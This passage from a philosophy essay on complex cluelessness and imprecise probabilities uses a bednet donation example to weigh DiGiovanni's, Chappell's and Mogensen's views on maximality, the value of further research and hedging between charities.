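The third premise seems the easiest to doubt. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) asks when people understand a problem well enough to trust a best guess and when they must suspend judgment. DiGiovanni's answer is that they should suspend judgment once the comparison between two acts depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is usable, but someone has to apply it to each pair of acts, and a few pairs might pass even if most fail.

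In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) rejects the conclusion and infers that at least one of the three premises is false, because he is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad overall than that all three are true. He also argues that the charge of arbitrariness conflates the question of how to arrive at a credence with the question of which credence the evidence supports. The evidence may support a precise credence even if nobody can describe a reliable way to find it.

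Chappell also proposes that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good distant effects, a principle he calls value correlation. In the bednet example, a donor who accepts this principle for gifts that save lives has a p above 0.5 and should give. A modest principle could settle the matter if the donor applies it to every member of the set.

One critic replies by imagining an "Anti-Richard", who agrees with Chappell about all the relevant considerations but guesses that nuclear war would be good in the long run. People can trust the judgment that jumping off a cliff is fatal, because evolution removed those who thought otherwise, but nothing similar has tested anyone's judgment about the total effects of a war. Chappell answers that people can raise the same kind of doubt about any philosophical question, including whether the past is a guide to the future, and have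 to decide which claims are more credible. Value correlation does seem a reasonable starting point, but a donor would have to weigh it against other considerations, such as the critic's point that saving human lives may also increase the number of animals that suffer on farms.

### Indeterminacy as unfinished thinking

On another view, a range shows only that someone has not finished thinking. Turning a vague opinion into a number takes effort that is often not worthwhile. With more reflection the range would narrow, perhaps to a single number.

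Suppose someone is offered a bet that gains 2 if the 20th decimal digit of pi is even and loses 1 if it is odd. Before working out the digit, they might say that their probability that it is even could end up anywhere from 0 to 1. But they can already guess that it is about as likely to end up at 1 as at 0, which gives the bet an expected value of about 0.5, so they should take it. Similarly, a donor unsure about population growth could estimate where further thought would lead and use that estimate now.

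DiGiovanni denies that his ranges are forecasts of a number he would reach by thinking longer. He expects some of them to remain however long he thinks, because the evidence and the principles for interpreting it don't determine a number. The pi example also has a symmetry between odd and even digits that the donor's question lacks. To predict where reflection would end, the donor has to weigh the same conflicting arguments again. If it could end anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the donor has no basis for weighting the possible results, the prediction is as indeterminate as the original opinion.

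This reply shows that a donor whose thinking is unfinished need not have a precise probability today. The range of probabilities might still disappear with unlimited thought, and the donor can't tell whether it would. Chappell calls it premature to rule out progress in advance. DiGiovanni points to a history of discoveries that reversed earlier views about which interventions do good. That history is a reason to distrust today's best guess, but it is also evidence that inquiry can turn up important considerations.

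### Does "do more research first" help?

The donor might therefore put off the gift and pay for research. In the bednet example, a perfect answer about population growth would be valuable under every probability in the range, since the donor could then give only if growth is good. But no available research would provide that answer. A more realistic study might examine how population growth has affected innovation in the past, without covering extinction. Suppose the study is equally likely to raise or lower each member's p by 0.05.

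| Probability that growth is good | Value of a perfect answer, in lives per gift | Value of the innovation study, in lives per gift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 0.475 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 0 |

After the study, the donor's range is either 0.45 to 0.65 or 0.35 to 0.55. Both ranges contain 0.475, so either option is still permitted whatever the study finds. DiGiovanni calls this kind of research futile because it settles the tractable parts of a question while the answer still depends on the rest. The study is futile if the donor wants every probability in the range to favor the same option. But it has value under probabilities near the middle of the initial range, and a precise Bayesian with a credence of 0.5 would give up as much as half a life per gift to have its results.

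Research also has long-run effects. DiGiovanni suggests that published findings could inspire people to campaign for a worse policy, draw money away from better projects or antagonise people who would otherwise have helped. Suppose these side effects could be worth anything from −3 to 3 lives per gift. The innovation study is then worth between −3 and 4, so under maximality the donor may commission it or not. A perfect answer would still be worth at least 4.6, but only because the example limits the side effects to 3. A donor who thinks a bednet could have long-run effects of 20 lives needs a reason to think research has smaller ones.

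Private research may avoid complex cluelessness. Someone who reads existing studies and tells nobody seems less likely to alter history than someone who changes the size of a population. The reader still faces simple cluelessness, but the effects involved cancel in expectation. The advice to do research first is therefore most plausible for private research, and less so for a large public programme. Even private research is useful only if it eventually changes what the donor does, and that act will also have uncertain long-run effects.

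DiGiovanni recommends more reflection on how to make decisions in this position. He compares the position to playing a card game without knowing the rules, where it makes sense to learn the rules before estimating odds. The advice is sensible, but he admits he cannot justify it with a precise value of information. If the total effects of reflection are also indeterminate, the case for it must rest on something else, such as a duty to understand what one is doing.

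Some evidence will also arrive too late. No one deciding whether to make a gift today can observe its effects on the population in 2500. Waiting, as Hill's agent would, does not avoid the problem, because children die of malaria in the meantime and their deaths also change the population. A stream of weak evidence may not help either. If the evidence could have occurred whatever the truth about the distant future, a vacuous probability stays vacuous, as it did when the agent could misread the marbles.

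### What precise Bayesians recommend

Greaves describes a sceptic who sees nothing special in this. On the sceptic's view, rational donors somehow settle on a credence and then do what has the highest expected value. A donor with a credence of 0.5 should give, but should first pay for the innovation study if it costs less than half a life per gift. A donor with a credence of 0.45 should keep the money. Donors with the same evidence may therefore act differently, but each has a definite answer about what to do. Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right.

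Defenders of this approach often say that it leads to better decisions. Lewis notes that people who put precise probabilities on geopolitical events do better than chance, and expects similar judgments about charities to be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that success in one field may not carry over to another. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out. The precise player's higher winnings in the coin-betting game could be counted, but nobody can measure the total effects of donors' gifts. The forecasting record gives some support to best guesses about effects over a few years, but very little to best guesses about effects over a few centuries.

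### Does maximality permit almost anything?

If distant effects are this uncertain, maximality may permit giving to the bednet charity, giving to Make-A-Wish, and perhaps giving nothing. A commenter on the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* asks whether altruists should then be indifferent between all possible actions. As with the car buyer, an altruist may be permitted to choose any of several options without being indifferent between them, but the practical result is similar because the rule hardly narrows the choice.

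DiGiovanni replies that maximality works well for ordinary goals. Someone who wants to avoid injury should take the pavement instead of wandering blindly into the road, because the pavement is safer under any plausible probability. He thinks the trouble comes from trying to improve the whole future impartially, and that donors can choose among the permitted options for other reasons. A donor might give bednets out of a duty to help people in desperate need. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it doesn't tell the donor which gift would have the best consequences, which is what they wanted to know.

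The rule also becomes less permissive when the donor has more options. Mogensen considers adding a family planning charity. If bednets do harm because population growth is bad, slower growth should do good. Suppose a gift to such a charity has the opposite effect on population and no other benefit, so it is worth 20 − 40p, and suppose granting a wish is worth 0.1.

| Use of the money | Expected value from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6 |
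|---|---|
| Bednets | −3 to 5 |
| Family planning | 4 to −4 |
| Granting a wish | 0.1 |
| Half to bednets, half to family planning | 0.5 |

Granting a wish is never the best option, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it if the donor must give everything to one charity, just as it permitted the sure thing h in the example from Schervish and colleagues. But if the donor can split the gift, the population effects cancel and the gift is worth 0.5 under every probability in the range. Maximality then excludes both granting a wish and keeping the money, so the donor can do better than keeping the money even without learning whether population growth is good.

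Real charities are unlikely to offset each other so neatly. Mogensen doubts that the evidence is strong enough to show that any particular family planning programme works without harmful side effects. The gifts would also have to offset each other's effects on politics, the environment and anything nobody has thought of. Even so, if a donor cannot narrow the range, looking for combinations of gifts that are less sensitive to it may be better than paying for another study.

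### Three kinds of ignorance

A probability range of 0.4 to 0.6 can represent different kinds of ignorance, which call for different responses. If the donor doesn't know how many deaths the nets prevent in a certain district, they can find out from a trial. Each additional village adds information, and the usual calculation shows when to stop adding villages.

Other questions cost too much to answer. Researchers could give nets to randomly chosen regions and follow birth rates for 30 years. Suppose this study would cost $9 million and, like the innovation study, would be worth half a life per gift at a credence of 0.5. At $4,500 a life, that is $2,250 per gift, so the study is worth funding only if it guides more than 4,000 gifts, or $18 million of giving. A single donor should not pay to reduce this ignorance, but a large foundation might if it can wait 30 years.

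For some questions, no evidence that could arrive before the donor has to choose would help. Whether one more surviving child changes the risk of extinction by one part in ten thousand trillion is probably such a question. More money or a larger sample would not narrow the donor's range of probabilities, so the donor would lose something by waiting and get no useful evidence in return.

The width of the range is the same in all three cases, so the donor has to look at what evidence is available. A practical test is to list the results a study could produce and work out which option would be best on each probability function in the set after each result. If some result would make the same option best on all of them, the donor can compare the value of that agreement with the study's price. If no result would do this, the study can at most help a donor who is willing to act on just one of the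 functions.
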